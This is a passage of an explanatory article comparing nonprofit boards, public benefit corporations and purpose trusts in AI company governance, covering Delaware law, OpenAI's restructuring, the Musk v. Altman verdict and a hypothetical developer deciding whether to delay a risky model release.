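# Corporate structure and judgement in the governance of AI companies: nonprofit boards, public benefit corporations and trusts

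## Whose interests a company must serve, and who can make it

A company's corporate structure is the set of lasting legal rules on who appoints and removes its directors, what those directors must weigh when making decisions, and who can sue them. Most technology companies use a standard form in which investors hold most of the power. Some developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have departed from this form, citing safety as their reason. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit in 2015, and that nonprofit now appoints the directors of the for-profit company that holds the business. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave a trust with no financial stake in the company the power to elect part of its board. Both companies accept that safety will sometimes cost money, and they have tried to settle in advance who decides what to do when it does.

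### Why safety and profit pull apart

A developer that spends three more months testing a model pays for the tests and loses three months of sales. If it skipped the tests and the model helped someone build a weapon, most of the harm would fall on people who own no shares in the company. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (Laster, 2024), a ruling of Delaware's Court of Chancery, gives the example of a factory choosing between a cheap, dirty process and a more expensive, clean one. If it picks the cheap process, its owners keep all the extra profit but bear only a small part of the pollution, because the whole neighbourhood shares it.

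The law professors McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, apply the same reasoning to AI, where the harms range from bad health advice to weapons of mass destruction. Investors and employees who hold shares both gain from an early release. The usual remedy for an externality is regulation, but McDonnell and Rozenshtein doubt that regulators can keep up, because they know less than the companies do, the companies can move abroad, and governments in a military race may not want to slow anyone down. These doubts are the reason for hoping that companies might restrain themselves.

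### How an ordinary Delaware corporation works

Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware, so its law is the usual model. Stockholders elect a board of directors, which runs the business or oversees the managers who do. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, holders of a majority of the votes can normally remove a director without giving a reason.

A company can separate control rights, the rights to vote on who runs it, from economic rights, the rights to share in its profits. At Meta, which owns Facebook, the public buys shares with one vote each, while insiders hold shares with ten. When Laster ruled, Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, owned 13.6% of the company's equity but controlled a majority of the votes.

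In a young company the investors usually have both. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes how venture capital firms ask for board seats and for preferred shares, which carry privileges that ordinary shares lack. Investors who control the board can hire and dismiss the senior managers. In one case the paper cites, one venture firm ended up with 60% of a startup and the founder with 3%.

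Directors owe the company and its stockholders fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act loyally and carefully on their behalf. Courts enforce these duties lightly. Under the business judgement rule, a court will not second-guess a decision, even one that turns out badly, if most of the directors had no conflict of interest and the board acted in good faith and with due care. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* describes this rule as the centrepiece of the state's corporate law. A director breaches the duty of care only through gross negligence, and a company's charter (its founding document) can free directors from paying damages even for that.

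Laster distinguishes what directors ought to do from the test a court applies afterwards. The duty is demanding, but the test is lenient enough to leave directors wide discretion. In the case before him, James McRitchie, a Meta stockholder, argued that most stockholders invest across the whole market, so any harm Meta does to the wider economy also harms them. His complaint contrasted the $5 billion that Meta's board cited as spending on safety with the $44 billion the company spent on buying back its own shares in 2021. Laster dismissed the suit. He held that directors owe their duties to stockholders as investors in that one company, and he called state corporate law "a poor vehicle for addressing externalities".

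This does not require a board to ignore outsiders. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024), a reply to the ruling, treats a board's freedom to reduce such harms as equally settled and criticizes Laster's broad wording for obscuring it. Directors also may not break the law for profit, so a legally binding safety rule applies to every company, whatever its form. The dispute over structure is about the choices the law leaves open.

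Laster also noted that founders who want something different can use the charter to narrow the company's purpose, limit its directors' powers or redirect their duties. The unusual structures of AI companies depend largely on that freedom.

### The other building blocks

A nonprofit corporation has no owners. It may earn a surplus, but it must spend the money on its stated purpose rather than distribute it as profit. A state attorney general supervises it. According to *Charities Regulation 101*, a guide from the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), the attorney general in most states can dissolve the organisation or pursue directors who breach their duties.

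The legal scholar Henry Hansmann gave the classic explanation of why anyone would choose a nonprofit form. Customers who cannot judge quality for themselves, such as families choosing a college, may trust a seller that has no owners who would profit from lowering it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* (2025) argues that this theory fits the world less well than it once did, since families can now learn a good deal about colleges from rankings, and most dental practices run for profit although patients can hardly check the work. The theory is still somewhat persuasive for AI, because outsiders have little means of checking how carefully a company tested its model.

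A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, its directors must balance that benefit, the stockholders' financial interests and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. The name can be confusing because in California law a "public benefit corporation" is a kind of nonprofit.

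In a trust, trustees hold property and must use it as the trust's founding document directs. Usually they hold it for named people. In a purpose trust they hold it for a stated aim, so there is no beneficiary who can go to court, and the document or a judge has to name a person who can hold the trustees to that aim.

A special share class is a set of shares with distinct rights. A Delaware charter can give the holders of one class the right to elect one or more directors, and only that class can then remove those directors without cause. The shares need not pay a dividend, so a charter can give control rights to someone with almost no economic rights. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds shares of this kind.

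### Three questions to ask of any structure

In 1943 US Supreme Court Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that calling someone a fiduciary "only begins" the analysis. A court must still ask to whom the person owes duties, what those duties are, how the person failed in them and what follows from the failure. Laster builds his ruling on those questions. By the time anyone sues, the directors are already in office, so these questions don't cover how they got there. For a company, one has to start earlier and ask who appoints and removes the directors, what the directors must weigh and who can enforce that duty.

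Larkfield is an invented AI developer with seven directors. Its testers find that a new model sometimes gives usable advice on making a pathogen, and they ask for a three-month delay, which would cost $150 million in sales. Under the structures where Larkfield has stockholders, outside investors hold 80% of the shares, and founders and staff hold the rest.

| Larkfield's form | Who appoints and removes the directors | What the directors must weigh | Who can enforce it |
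|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corporation | Stockholders, which in practice means the investors | The long-term value of Larkfield to its stockholders | Stockholders, before courts that usually defer to the board |
| Nonprofit | Usually the board itself | The stated purpose | The attorney general |
| PBC | Stockholders, again the investors | The balance of profit, affected people and the stated benefit | Stockholders who together own at least 2% of the shares |
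| PBC with a purpose trust that holds a special share | Trustees choose four directors and the other stockholders choose three | The same balance | The same stockholders in court; the trustees by replacing their four directors |

As an ordinary corporation, Larkfield could lawfully delay the model's release. The board would reason that a scandal would damage the company in the long run, and a court would defer to that decision, as it would to a careful decision to release on time. In this example, fiduciary duty constrains the directors much less than the investors' vote does, because investors who want the $150 million can replace a board that gives it up.

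If Larkfield is a PBC, its directors can say openly that they will delay even though it will cost stockholders money, without having to argue that safety is profitable. But the same investors elect them, and a board that prefers the sales can decide against the delay. Only stockholders can sue over how the directors balance these interests, so the people a pathogen would hurt have no claim against them. McDonnell and Rozenshtein object to the form because a company can use the public as a pretext, and little in the form prevents it. On the Larkfield facts, they are right about a board that is unwilling to delay, though the PBC form does give a willing board more room to do so.

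A nonprofit board has no investors, so it can wait three months and nobody with money at stake can remove it. But a nonprofit Larkfield also has no shares to sell, and must pay for its computers with gifts, loans and sales. McDonnell and Rozenshtein consider this a serious handicap in an industry that needs so much capital. They also worry about accountability, because a board that chooses its own successors may be careless or wrong about its mission. The attorney general is then often the only outsider with the authority to step in, and the country has 1.8 million nonprofit organisations, according to Open Casebook's *Non-Profit Corporations, Charities, and Foundations*. A nonprofit can also control a for-profit company, so that investors put money into the company without getting a vote on the nonprofit's board. McDonnell and Rozenshtein recount that OpenAI began as a nonprofit alone and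 adopted this arrangement when donations fell short.

With the trust in place, four of the seven directors can vote for the delay and keep their seats even if investors are angry. The trustees can also remove any of the four who put sales first. Their power lies in the vote, because they could not easily sue over how the directors balance competing interests. A suit requires a 2% stake, and the trustees' single special share falls far short of that. Somebody must also choose the trustees, tell them what to weigh and hold them to it, so the same three questions apply to them. McDonnell and Rozenshtein nevertheless find designs of this kind more promising than the plain PBC, because they change who holds power over the decision-makers.

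The table leaves out some pressures that no charter controls. Larkfield's investors may refuse to fund the next model, and its staff may leave for a competitor.

### Structure, procedure and judgement

A school deciding whether to close for snow has the same problem on a small scale. Its structure is that the governors appoint the head teacher, who has the power to close the school. The school might also have a decision procedure, meaning agreed steps for one kind of decision that set what triggers it, who decides, on what evidence, and with what notice and review. For example, whenever the forecast shows more than five centimetres of snow, the head might have to check the roads with the bus company at six o'clock, decide by half past, text the parents at once and explain the decision to the governors that week. Judgement is the quality of the choices people make where structure and procedure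 leave them free, such as whether to close the school for four centimetres of sleet on an icy hill.

Authority, judgement and procedure can fail separately. Suppose a head teacher has undoubted authority to close the school and reads the weather correctly, but doesn't text parents until a quarter to nine, when half the children are at the gate. The parents are furious, the governors waver, and the school opens after all because the head had no procedure for closing it. A head who had a good procedure but misread every forecast would do no better.

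In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. He was back within five days, after nearly 670 of some 700 employees had signed a letter attacking the board's conduct and competence (quoted in Fan and Nguyen). People who draw lessons from the episode disagree about whether the failure was one of structure, procedure or judgement.

### The question in dispute

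People disagree about whether a PBC, a trust that elects directors, or a mix of the two aligns a company's commercial incentives with safety better than a nonprofit board does, and about how much any legal form can do. Defenders of nonprofit control hold that only a board with no owners to satisfy can be relied on to turn money down. Advocates of the PBC argue that a duty to balance interests lets a company raise the capital that AI development requires and still protects directors who put safety ahead of returns. Those who favour a trust think that the choice of directors matters more than the wording of their duties, and want people who do not profit from the company to make it. Some critics of all these designs object that investors get their way regardless, and others that the designs give great power to a few people who are accountable to nobody. Others hold that good judgement, and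 procedures agreed before a crisis, matter more than any structure.

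## The case for control by a nonprofit board

Henry Hansmann argued in 1980 that people trust nonprofits when the person paying cannot tell whether the other side has kept the bargain, a problem he called contract failure. His theory covers donors as well as customers. A donor who pays to feed people in a distant famine, for example, will probably never learn whether the food arrived. The owner of a business could ship less food and keep the savings, while a nonprofit's managers gain less by cheating because they cannot keep a surplus for themselves. *Assessing the "Contract Failure" Explanation for Nonprofit Organizations and Their Tax-Exempt Status* gives nursing care as another example, since the payer sees little of the work.

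The argument applies only partly to AI safety. In Hansmann's argument, customers prefer a nonprofit because poor quality would hurt them, but an unsafe model mostly hurts people who did not buy it. A software firm that pays for a model to write good code may never ask whether the model would also help a stranger make a pathogen, so the firm does not reward a developer for being careful.

*Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* limits contract failure to donors, arguing that nonprofits built to serve customers solve a different problem. This narrower version fits the early OpenAI fairly well, since its donors gave money for a purpose they had little means of supervising. However, *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) finds that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy, and rejects the method of comparing what nonprofit and for-profit managers would gain by cheating. In an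 AI company, a ban on paying out profits might not be enough, because a chief executive who will never receive a dividend may still want to build the most capable model first or to run a bigger organisation.

The better argument for a nonprofit board is that its directors must put the mission ahead of profit. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), a Delaware court held that people who control a charity with a limited purpose have a special duty to advance that purpose and protect the charity's assets. A PBC's directors balance profit against other interests, but a nonprofit's directors treat profit only as a means to its mission. If Larkfield were a nonprofit, the $150 million cost of delay would matter only so far as losing the money damaged the mission.

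That difference is real, but the board could still reason that the $150 million buys computers, that the computers keep Larkfield ahead of less careful rivals, and that the mission therefore requires an early release.

### OpenAI's design from 2015 to 2023

OpenAI's founders did not want Google to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In a May 2015 email, Sam Altman suggested a project in which "some sort of nonprofit" would hold the technology for the world while the staff earned startup-like pay. Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, quotes the email. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in December 2015. OpenAI (2025) later wrote to California's attorney general that its founders had thought a public charity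 was the most effective vehicle for the mission.

OpenAI's nonprofit raised $130.5 million in donations. It adopted a Charter, a public statement of principles, which included an unusual promise known as the stop-and-assist clause. If a safety-conscious project that shared OpenAI's values came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it.

By 2019 OpenAI's leaders had concluded that it needed billions of dollars for computing, far more than donors would give. OpenAI (2019) announced a new for-profit company, OpenAI LP, to raise the money. In a limited partnership like this one, a general partner runs the business and limited partners share in the profits. The nonprofit was the general partner, and the investors and employees were the limited partners, so the people with most of the economic rights had no control rights. Greg Brockman, a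 co-founder, said that OpenAI had not formed a PBC because it needed to write its own rules on the duty to the Charter, limits on returns and full control by the nonprofit.

The nonprofit's board then had eight members, three of them OpenAI employees. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the partnership at any one time. Directors with a stake could not vote on decisions, such as payouts, where the investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Such conflicts were plausible because Reid Hoffman sat on the board while his charitable foundation was an investor.

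Everyone who invested, or took a job with equity, signed an agreement that the Charter came first even if they lost some or all of their stake. The company put this in a large purple box at the start of the paperwork. In a later operating agreement, the company warned investors that it might never make a profit and had no obligation to, and advised them to treat their money "in the spirit of a donation". Not for Private Gain (2025), in a follow-up to the open letter, quotes a term that gives the mission precedence over any obligation to generate a profit. If Larkfield had copied these documents, an investor angry about the three-month delay would have signed away most grounds for complaint, but could still refuse to fund the next model.

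#### How the profit cap worked

OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and expected to set lower multiples in later rounds. Anything above the cap went to the nonprofit. An investor who put in $10 million could therefore receive at most $1 billion. If that stake earned $1.5 billion, the nonprofit would receive the remaining $500 million, but if it earned $400 million, the investor would keep all of it.

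So the cap made no difference to an investor's incentives until the company had succeeded on an enormous scale, which was the case it was meant for. OpenAI expected AGI, if it came, to create orders of magnitude more value than the company would owe its investors and staff. Altman said in 2021 that with very powerful AI "you do not want an incentive to maximize profit indefinitely".

It is less clear how firmly the cap would have held. *The Economist* reported in 2023 that a rule change would let it rise, according to a passage quoted in *Four predictions about OpenAI's plans to retain nonprofit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The same post estimates that if OpenAI was worth $3 billion or less in 2019, the first investors would already have reached the cap at a valuation of $300 billion. That estimate ignores the dilution of early stakes as OpenAI raised more money, so they would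 probably have reached it later. Even so, a cap that rises as investors approach it protects the nonprofit less than a fixed one.

#### Who would decide that AGI had arrived

Sam Altman testified before the US Senate in May 2023 that OpenAI reserved AGI technologies for the nonprofit to govern. Microsoft had announced another multibillion-dollar investment that January but had no seat on the board. Its contract also gave it no right to AGI technologies, according to *Not for Private Gain*.

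Somebody therefore had to decide when a system counted as AGI, and the decision fell to the nonprofit's board because it controlled the company. By declaring that AGI had arrived, the directors would cut a major investor off from what might be the most valuable product in history. OpenAI's definition does not specify how to measure "most economically valuable work", so two careful directors could look at the same system and disagree. The structure gave the board the authority to decide, but the quality of the decision would have depended on the directors' judgement and whatever procedure they had for reaching it.

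### What experts thought in 2023

While this design was in force, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked specialists what companies trying to build AGI should do (*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, 2023). They invited 92 people from such companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied between 26 April and 8 May 2023. About half of the respondents worked at AI companies.

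The survey supports nonprofit control only indirectly, because none of the 50 practices respondents rated was a board required to put society above profit. When asked what was missing from the list, one respondent proposed an independent board with technical safety expertise and a mandate to place society's benefit above profit and shareholder value. Several others raised the balance between profit and public benefit, and two wanted companies to adopt a clause like OpenAI's stop-and-assist promise. Other respondents had no chance to rate these suggestions, so how widely they were supported is unknown.

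The closest item on the list was a permanent board committee to oversee risk management. Of the 37 people who answered, 30 (81.1%) agreed, two disagreed and four said they did not know. But an ordinary corporation can have a risk committee too. Schuett and colleagues also suspect that their abstract wording made it easy to agree, because respondents did not have to choose between, say, a nonprofit board and a PBC.

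### What the 2025 signatories feared losing

*Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission* (OpenAI, December 2024) set out a plan to end the arrangement. A PBC would run the business, and the nonprofit would no longer control it. The nonprofit would hold shares in the PBC and fund charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

The open letter of April 2025 responded to this plan. Fortune counted more than 30 signatories, nine of them former OpenAI employees. The signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz, and several professors of corporate law. They listed six safeguards that OpenAI had under nonprofit control and said what they thought would happen to each.

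| Safeguard under nonprofit control | Under the December 2024 plan, according to the signatories |
|---|---|
| Profit ranks below the charitable purpose | Lost |
| Leaders owe a duty to that purpose, which attorneys general can enforce | Lost |
| Investors' profits have a cap, and the nonprofit owns the rest | Lost, according to rumour |
| OpenAI commits to a majority of independent directors | Unknown |
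| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | Lost by default |
| OpenAI keeps its stop-and-assist promise | Unknown |

The two "unknown" entries and the rumour show how little OpenAI had disclosed, and they are weaker evidence than the rest. The signatories' case depends mostly on the enforceable duty. Under the plan, an attorney general could no longer enforce a duty to the public against the people building AGI. Stockholders could sue the PBC's directors over how they balanced profit and mission, but stockholders have a financial reason to favour profit.

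They also argued that no price could make up for the loss of control. A larger endowment would help a charity that funds schools, but this charity's purpose was to make AGI go well, and it already controlled one of the few companies that might build it. They compared the plan to a nonprofit for safe nuclear technology selling the Manhattan Project in 1943 to support other good causes.

OpenAI's main reason for the change was competition. In a court filing, it said that every major rival could offer investors and staff conventional equity. Some of its recent investors had insisted on terms that would free them from funding commitments, or return their money with interest, if OpenAI failed to simplify its capital structure. OpenAI also complained that under the existing structure the board could not "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission".

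The signatories answered that the board could already consider investors whenever doing so served the mission, but could not favour them at the mission's expense. They suspected that OpenAI wanted the freedom to do that. They also noted that OpenAI had explained why investors disliked the profit caps but not why removing the caps required removing the nonprofit. OpenAI's later restructuring supported this point. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, and under the structure it adopted that October, investors hold conventional stock while the nonprofit appoints the company's directors, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

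Some of the evidence in Not for Private Gain also counts against its case. To show that OpenAI did not deserve the benefit of the doubt, the signatories cited press reports that it had cut the time for safety testing, failed to give a safety team the 20% of computing power it had promised, and pressed departing staff to sign severe non-disparagement agreements. If the reports are right, all of this happened under nonprofit control. The letter answers this objection in a footnote, arguing that the proper response to a breach is to enforce the commitment, not abolish it.

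This is a fair answer to OpenAI's plan but a weaker defence of the design itself, as the signatories partly concede. They wrote that the safeguards "were apparently not enough to prevent management from pushing to remove them". They asked the attorneys general to ensure that the board had independent members, its own staff and budget, expertise, and prompt answers from management. Without these, a board with complete legal control of a company may not know which decisions to block.

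### Who can hold the board to its mission

A nonprofit has no owners who can vote out directors for drifting from the mission or giving way to a forceful chief executive, so it depends mainly on state attorneys general to correct them. Delaware, where OpenAI incorporated, makes its attorney general responsible for protecting a charity's beneficiaries, as the court confirmed in *Oberly*. California has a similar rule for charitable assets held there. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, wanted California's attorney general to investigate whether OpenAI's for-profit side had come to control the nonprofit. In a letter, the group reminded the attorney general that the office can sue to dissolve a nonprofit that fails to carry out its purposes or is persistently mismanaged.

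Dissolution is a crude remedy for a safety problem, because it would destroy the board that is supposed to restrain the company. The threat of a lawsuit is more useful as leverage. When OpenAI gave notice of its change of corporate form in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware both obtained conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI sets out California's. Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, said her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom", which Not for Private Gain's *November update* quotes with approval.

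Supervision by an attorney general works best when a charity wants to sell something or hand over control, because a transaction of that size is hard to miss. But if a company decided to test a model for two weeks instead of three months, the attorney general would ordinarily learn of it after the release, from the newspapers or a whistleblower.

Few other people can sue, and members of the public generally cannot, even when the charity exists for their benefit. Directors can usually sue over their fellow directors' conduct, and some courts will hear a person with a special interest in the charity. *Not for Private Gain* called for both groups to be able to enforce OpenAI's duty to its mission alongside the attorneys general.

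### *Musk v. Altman*

Elon Musk, a co-founder who left the board in 2018, tried to enforce the mission himself. He had put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. He alleged that the two men had profited from abandoning the founding mission, which they denied. He also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that he wanted $150 billion redirected to a charitable trust and the for-profit structure undone.

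The three-week trial in Oakland covered OpenAI's founding, Brockman's journal and the board's brief dismissal of Altman in 2023. On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. They did not get past the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it that day and dismissed the case. Michigan Public (2026) quotes her as finding "a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding".

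The legal ground was the statute of limitations, the deadline for bringing a claim. Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. Given when he sued, the cut-off dates were August 2021 for the first count and August 2022 for the second, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). Musk said he had not understood the full extent of OpenAI's transformation until 2023. OpenAI replied that someone so close to its early workings should have known much sooner. It had publicly announced the capped-profit company in March 2019.

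Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. His company xAI has a separate appeal there, unrelated to the nonprofit's mission, over a claim that OpenAI stole trade secrets.

The verdict prevents Musk from pursuing these claims unless an appeal succeeds, but it leaves open whether OpenAI's leaders betrayed the mission, as the title of Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman fight heads to appeal with core claims untested* correctly indicates. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, the jurors also did not need to consider Microsoft's part in the alleged breach, or OpenAI's defence that Musk had acted improperly by trying to hire its staff for a rival business. The jury did not decide any claim that an attorney general might bring.

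The result is discouraging for anyone relying on private lawsuits to protect a mission. A charity can move away from its purpose through a series of small, arguable decisions. A donor who sues over the first of them has little evidence, but may miss the deadline by waiting for more. The people who can afford such a case may also have motives besides protecting the mission. Musk founded xAI, a direct competitor of OpenAI, in 2023. In early 2018, according to International Business Times, he had proposed taking control of OpenAI himself or folding it into Tesla, his car company.

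## The case for the public benefit corporation

OpenAI's nonprofit collected $130.5 million in donations. Anthropic, a PBC, raised $81.3 billion, more than 600 times as much, when it listed on Nasdaq in November 2026 (The Paypers, *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*, 2026). Supporters of the PBC cite this difference to argue that a company developing advanced AI needs investors, and that the PBC form lets it sell them ordinary shares without promising to put their profit first. Its directors may lawfully give up profit for the mission, and may refuse a takeover bid that would enrich stockholders at the public's expense.

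### Selling shares in a PBC

Anthropic's listing strongly supports the claim about money. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the company priced its shares at $83, above its target range of $70 to $78, and that they closed 17% higher on the first day. It also planned to sell another $26 billion of shares privately to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. No stock market debut on record had raised as much. Investors had lowered their valuations of Anthropic in the weeks before, but The Paypers links the cuts to a briefing on the company's finances and a fall in technology shares, and does not mention its legal form.

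The listing is weaker evidence about safety. Anthropic's revenue rose 1,300% to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Investors attracted by that growth may have ignored the charter, or assumed that the board would never use its freedom at their expense.

A few smaller PBCs were already on the stock market. Boston 25 News names Warby Parker, which sells glasses, the insurer Lemonade and the software developer Veeva Systems. Veeva is the most interesting because it listed as an ordinary corporation in 2013 and converted in 2021, so people who had bought conventional shares accepted the change. These companies show that a PBC can have public stockholders, but not that its board will put the public benefit ahead of those stockholders' returns. A company that sells glasses seldom has to choose between $150 million and the risk of a pathogen. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech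 Policy Institute, said that "the real test" comes when the public benefit becomes costly.

### What Delaware's statute requires

Delaware's PBC provisions took effect in August 2013, and the state amended them in 2020. Its latest changes to corporate law, described in Richards, Layton & Finger's *2026 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026), did not amend them.

Section 362 of the Delaware Code requires a PBC's charter to name at least one specific public benefit. This can be a positive effect, or a reduction of a negative effect, on people or interests other than the stockholders. Making a model less likely to help someone build a weapon would qualify. The stated benefit has more legal weight than a slogan such as "Don't Be Evil", which appeared in Google's 2004 prospectus but was not legally binding.

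However, the founders choose the benefit, and the statute also accepts scientific, technological and economic benefits. If Larkfield's charter named "bringing the advantages of AI to as many people as possible", its directors could cite the public benefit, perhaps in good faith, as a reason to release the model on time. Kreps worries about a Silicon Valley "bubble" in which people sincerely believe that their work is good for humanity and may not ask how to measure that.

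Section 365 requires directors to balance stockholders' returns, the interests of affected people and the stated benefit, without weighting or ranking them. Directors can therefore give safety a great deal of weight or very little and still say they balanced the three interests.

A court would probably accept either answer. Directors meet their duties under section 365 if their decision is informed and disinterested, and is "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Larkfield's board would risk failing this test if it had never read the testers' report, or if a director had a private deal that depended on the release date. If the directors read the report, argued about it and released the model anyway, a stockholder would have to show that no sensible person could have agreed with them.

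Under section 365, owning Larkfield shares would not by itself count as a conflict of interest, even though a director with many shares gains from an early release. A charter can free directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Under section 365, a director without a conflict who fails to balance has done neither, unless the charter provides otherwise. The charter can therefore protect that director from damages. This has been the default since 2020; before then, a company had to write it into its charter. A company serious about its mission could write in a stricter rule, but it would then have to persuade people to serve as directors despite the greater risk of paying damages.

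#### The periodic report

At least every two years, section 366 requires a PBC to send its stockholders a statement on how it has promoted the stated benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The statement must include:

- the board's objectives
- the standards the board uses to measure progress
- facts about the results, based on those standards
- an assessment of the company's success

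The board sets its own objectives and standards. Nobody outside the company has to check the statement, and the company doesn't have to publish it, though a charter can require publication, more frequent statements or third-party certification. Larkfield's board could set itself the objective of testing every model before release. It could then report that it had fully met this objective in the year in which it overruled its testers, because it had tested the model.

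A stock market listing may reveal more than this statement does. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, expects Anthropic to disclose much more as a public company, partly because securities law requires it and partly because the company will want investors to trust it. An ordinary corporation that lists its shares faces the same pressures.

### The sale of Twitter

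Gadinis uses Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter to explain what a PBC is for. He asks us to imagine that Twitter's directors distrusted Musk and thought he would police public debate unfairly. Musk had offered far more than their advisers said the company was worth, so Gadinis thinks the directors would have breached their fiduciary duties by refusing, and that a public benefit charter is meant to prevent this situation.

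Jeffrey Gordon, a law professor at Columbia, rejects the premise. In *The Twitter Board Bears Personal Responsibility for a Bad Outcome*, published on the University of Oxford Faculty of Law blogs, he argues that a Delaware board may refuse any offer for the company, for example because it believes that the shares will be worth more in the long run or that the buyer would harm the community. He cites *Paramount Communications v. Time* (1989), in which Time's board preferred a merger with Warner to a much higher cash bid from Paramount, partly because the merger terms protected the editorial independence of *Time* magazine. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed the board's defences against the bid.

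Twitter's directors were also hard to remove. Stockholders elected only a third of them each year, and the board could use a poison pill, a device that makes it ruinously expensive to buy control of a company without the board's consent. According to Gordon, Musk could not have taken over the board until the 2024 annual meeting. In *How Twitter Pushed Stakeholders Under The Bus*, Bebchuk, Kastiel and Toniolo (2023) also treat what happened as a choice, concluding that Twitter's leaders disregarded stakeholders' interests when they negotiated the sale.

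If Gordon is right about the law, the Twitter sale is weak evidence for the PBC. Twitter's directors already had the freedom that Gadinis wanted to give them, and they still sold the company. The defences that would have let them resist the sale came from the rules on electing directors, which a PBC charter does not change.

Gordon does allow an exception, which gives the PBC a smaller but real use. Once an ordinary board has put the company up for sale, or has agreed to a deal that would hand it to a new controller, it must get the stockholders the best immediate price and can no longer favour a bidder for the public's sake. Under the wording of section 365, however, a PBC's directors must keep balancing stockholders' interests against others' during a sale.

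Suppose Larkfield is up for sale. One bidder offers $12 billion and plans to close the testing team, while another offers $11 billion and would keep it. An ordinary board would have to take the $12 billion, but a PBC's board could recommend the lower bid and explain why. The stockholders would still vote on the merger, and investors with 80% of the shares could reject a deal that paid them $800 million less.

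### Who can sue

Section 367 requires stockholders who sue over the balancing duty to own at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a national exchange, they need either 2% of the shares or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. Two percent of a $100 million company is $2 million, so the $2 million figure applies to any larger listed company.

OpenAI has been a PBC since October 2025 and is still private. Its March 2026 funding round valued it at $852 billion, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value* gives a November valuation of $1.25 trillion. Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion at the end of its first day of trading.

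| Company | Value | Smallest holding that can sue |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI in March 2026 (private) | $852 billion | 2%, or about $17 billion of stock |
| OpenAI in November 2026 (private) | $1.25 trillion | 2%, or about $25 billion of stock |
| Anthropic after its first day of trading (listed) | About $1.3 trillion | $2 million of stock, or about 20,600 shares |

The dollar figures for OpenAI are approximate, since the law counts shares and some classes of share may be worth more than others, but the contrast with Anthropic is still large. At a private company of OpenAI's size, only giant investors or a large group of employees could bring a case. At Anthropic, a case requires holding about 0.00015% of the company, which many wealthy individuals and almost any pension fund could afford. If OpenAI lists its shares, which The Paypers expects as early as 2027, its threshold will drop in the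 same way.

A private Larkfield would be easier to sue than a private OpenAI. Larkfield's founders and staff hold 20% of its shares, so a group of them could pool 2% of the company's shares and sue over the cancelled delay.

A low threshold lets more investors of every kind sue, but it doesn't improve their chances of winning. For example, a fund that thought Anthropic too cautious could buy $2 million of stock and complain that the board had neglected the fund's returns, but the same lenient standard would protect the directors. This protection for cautious boards is perhaps the statute's best feature for safety, although a suit against a reckless board would be about as hopeless.

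### Leaving the form

The stockholders who elect a PBC's board can also vote to give up its PBC status. Until 2020, the Delaware Code required two-thirds of a PBC's voting stock to approve dropping its public benefit or merging into a company without one. The 2020 amendments removed that rule, so the ordinary procedure for changing a charter now applies. The board proposes the change and a majority of the voting stock approves it, unless the charter requires more.

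Delaware made it easier to become a PBC at the same time, which suits supporters who want the form to spread. But a bloc with a cooperative board can now abandon the company's mission with 51% of the votes, where it once needed 67%. The amendment makes no difference at Larkfield, because the investors' 80% is enough under either threshold.

The other 2020 changes also favoured companies. Section 367's ownership threshold used to apply only to derivative suits, which a stockholder brings on the company's behalf, but now applies to every suit over the balancing duty. Section 363 still bars a nonprofit corporation from merging with a PBC, so a charity cannot become a PBC by that route.

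#### xAI

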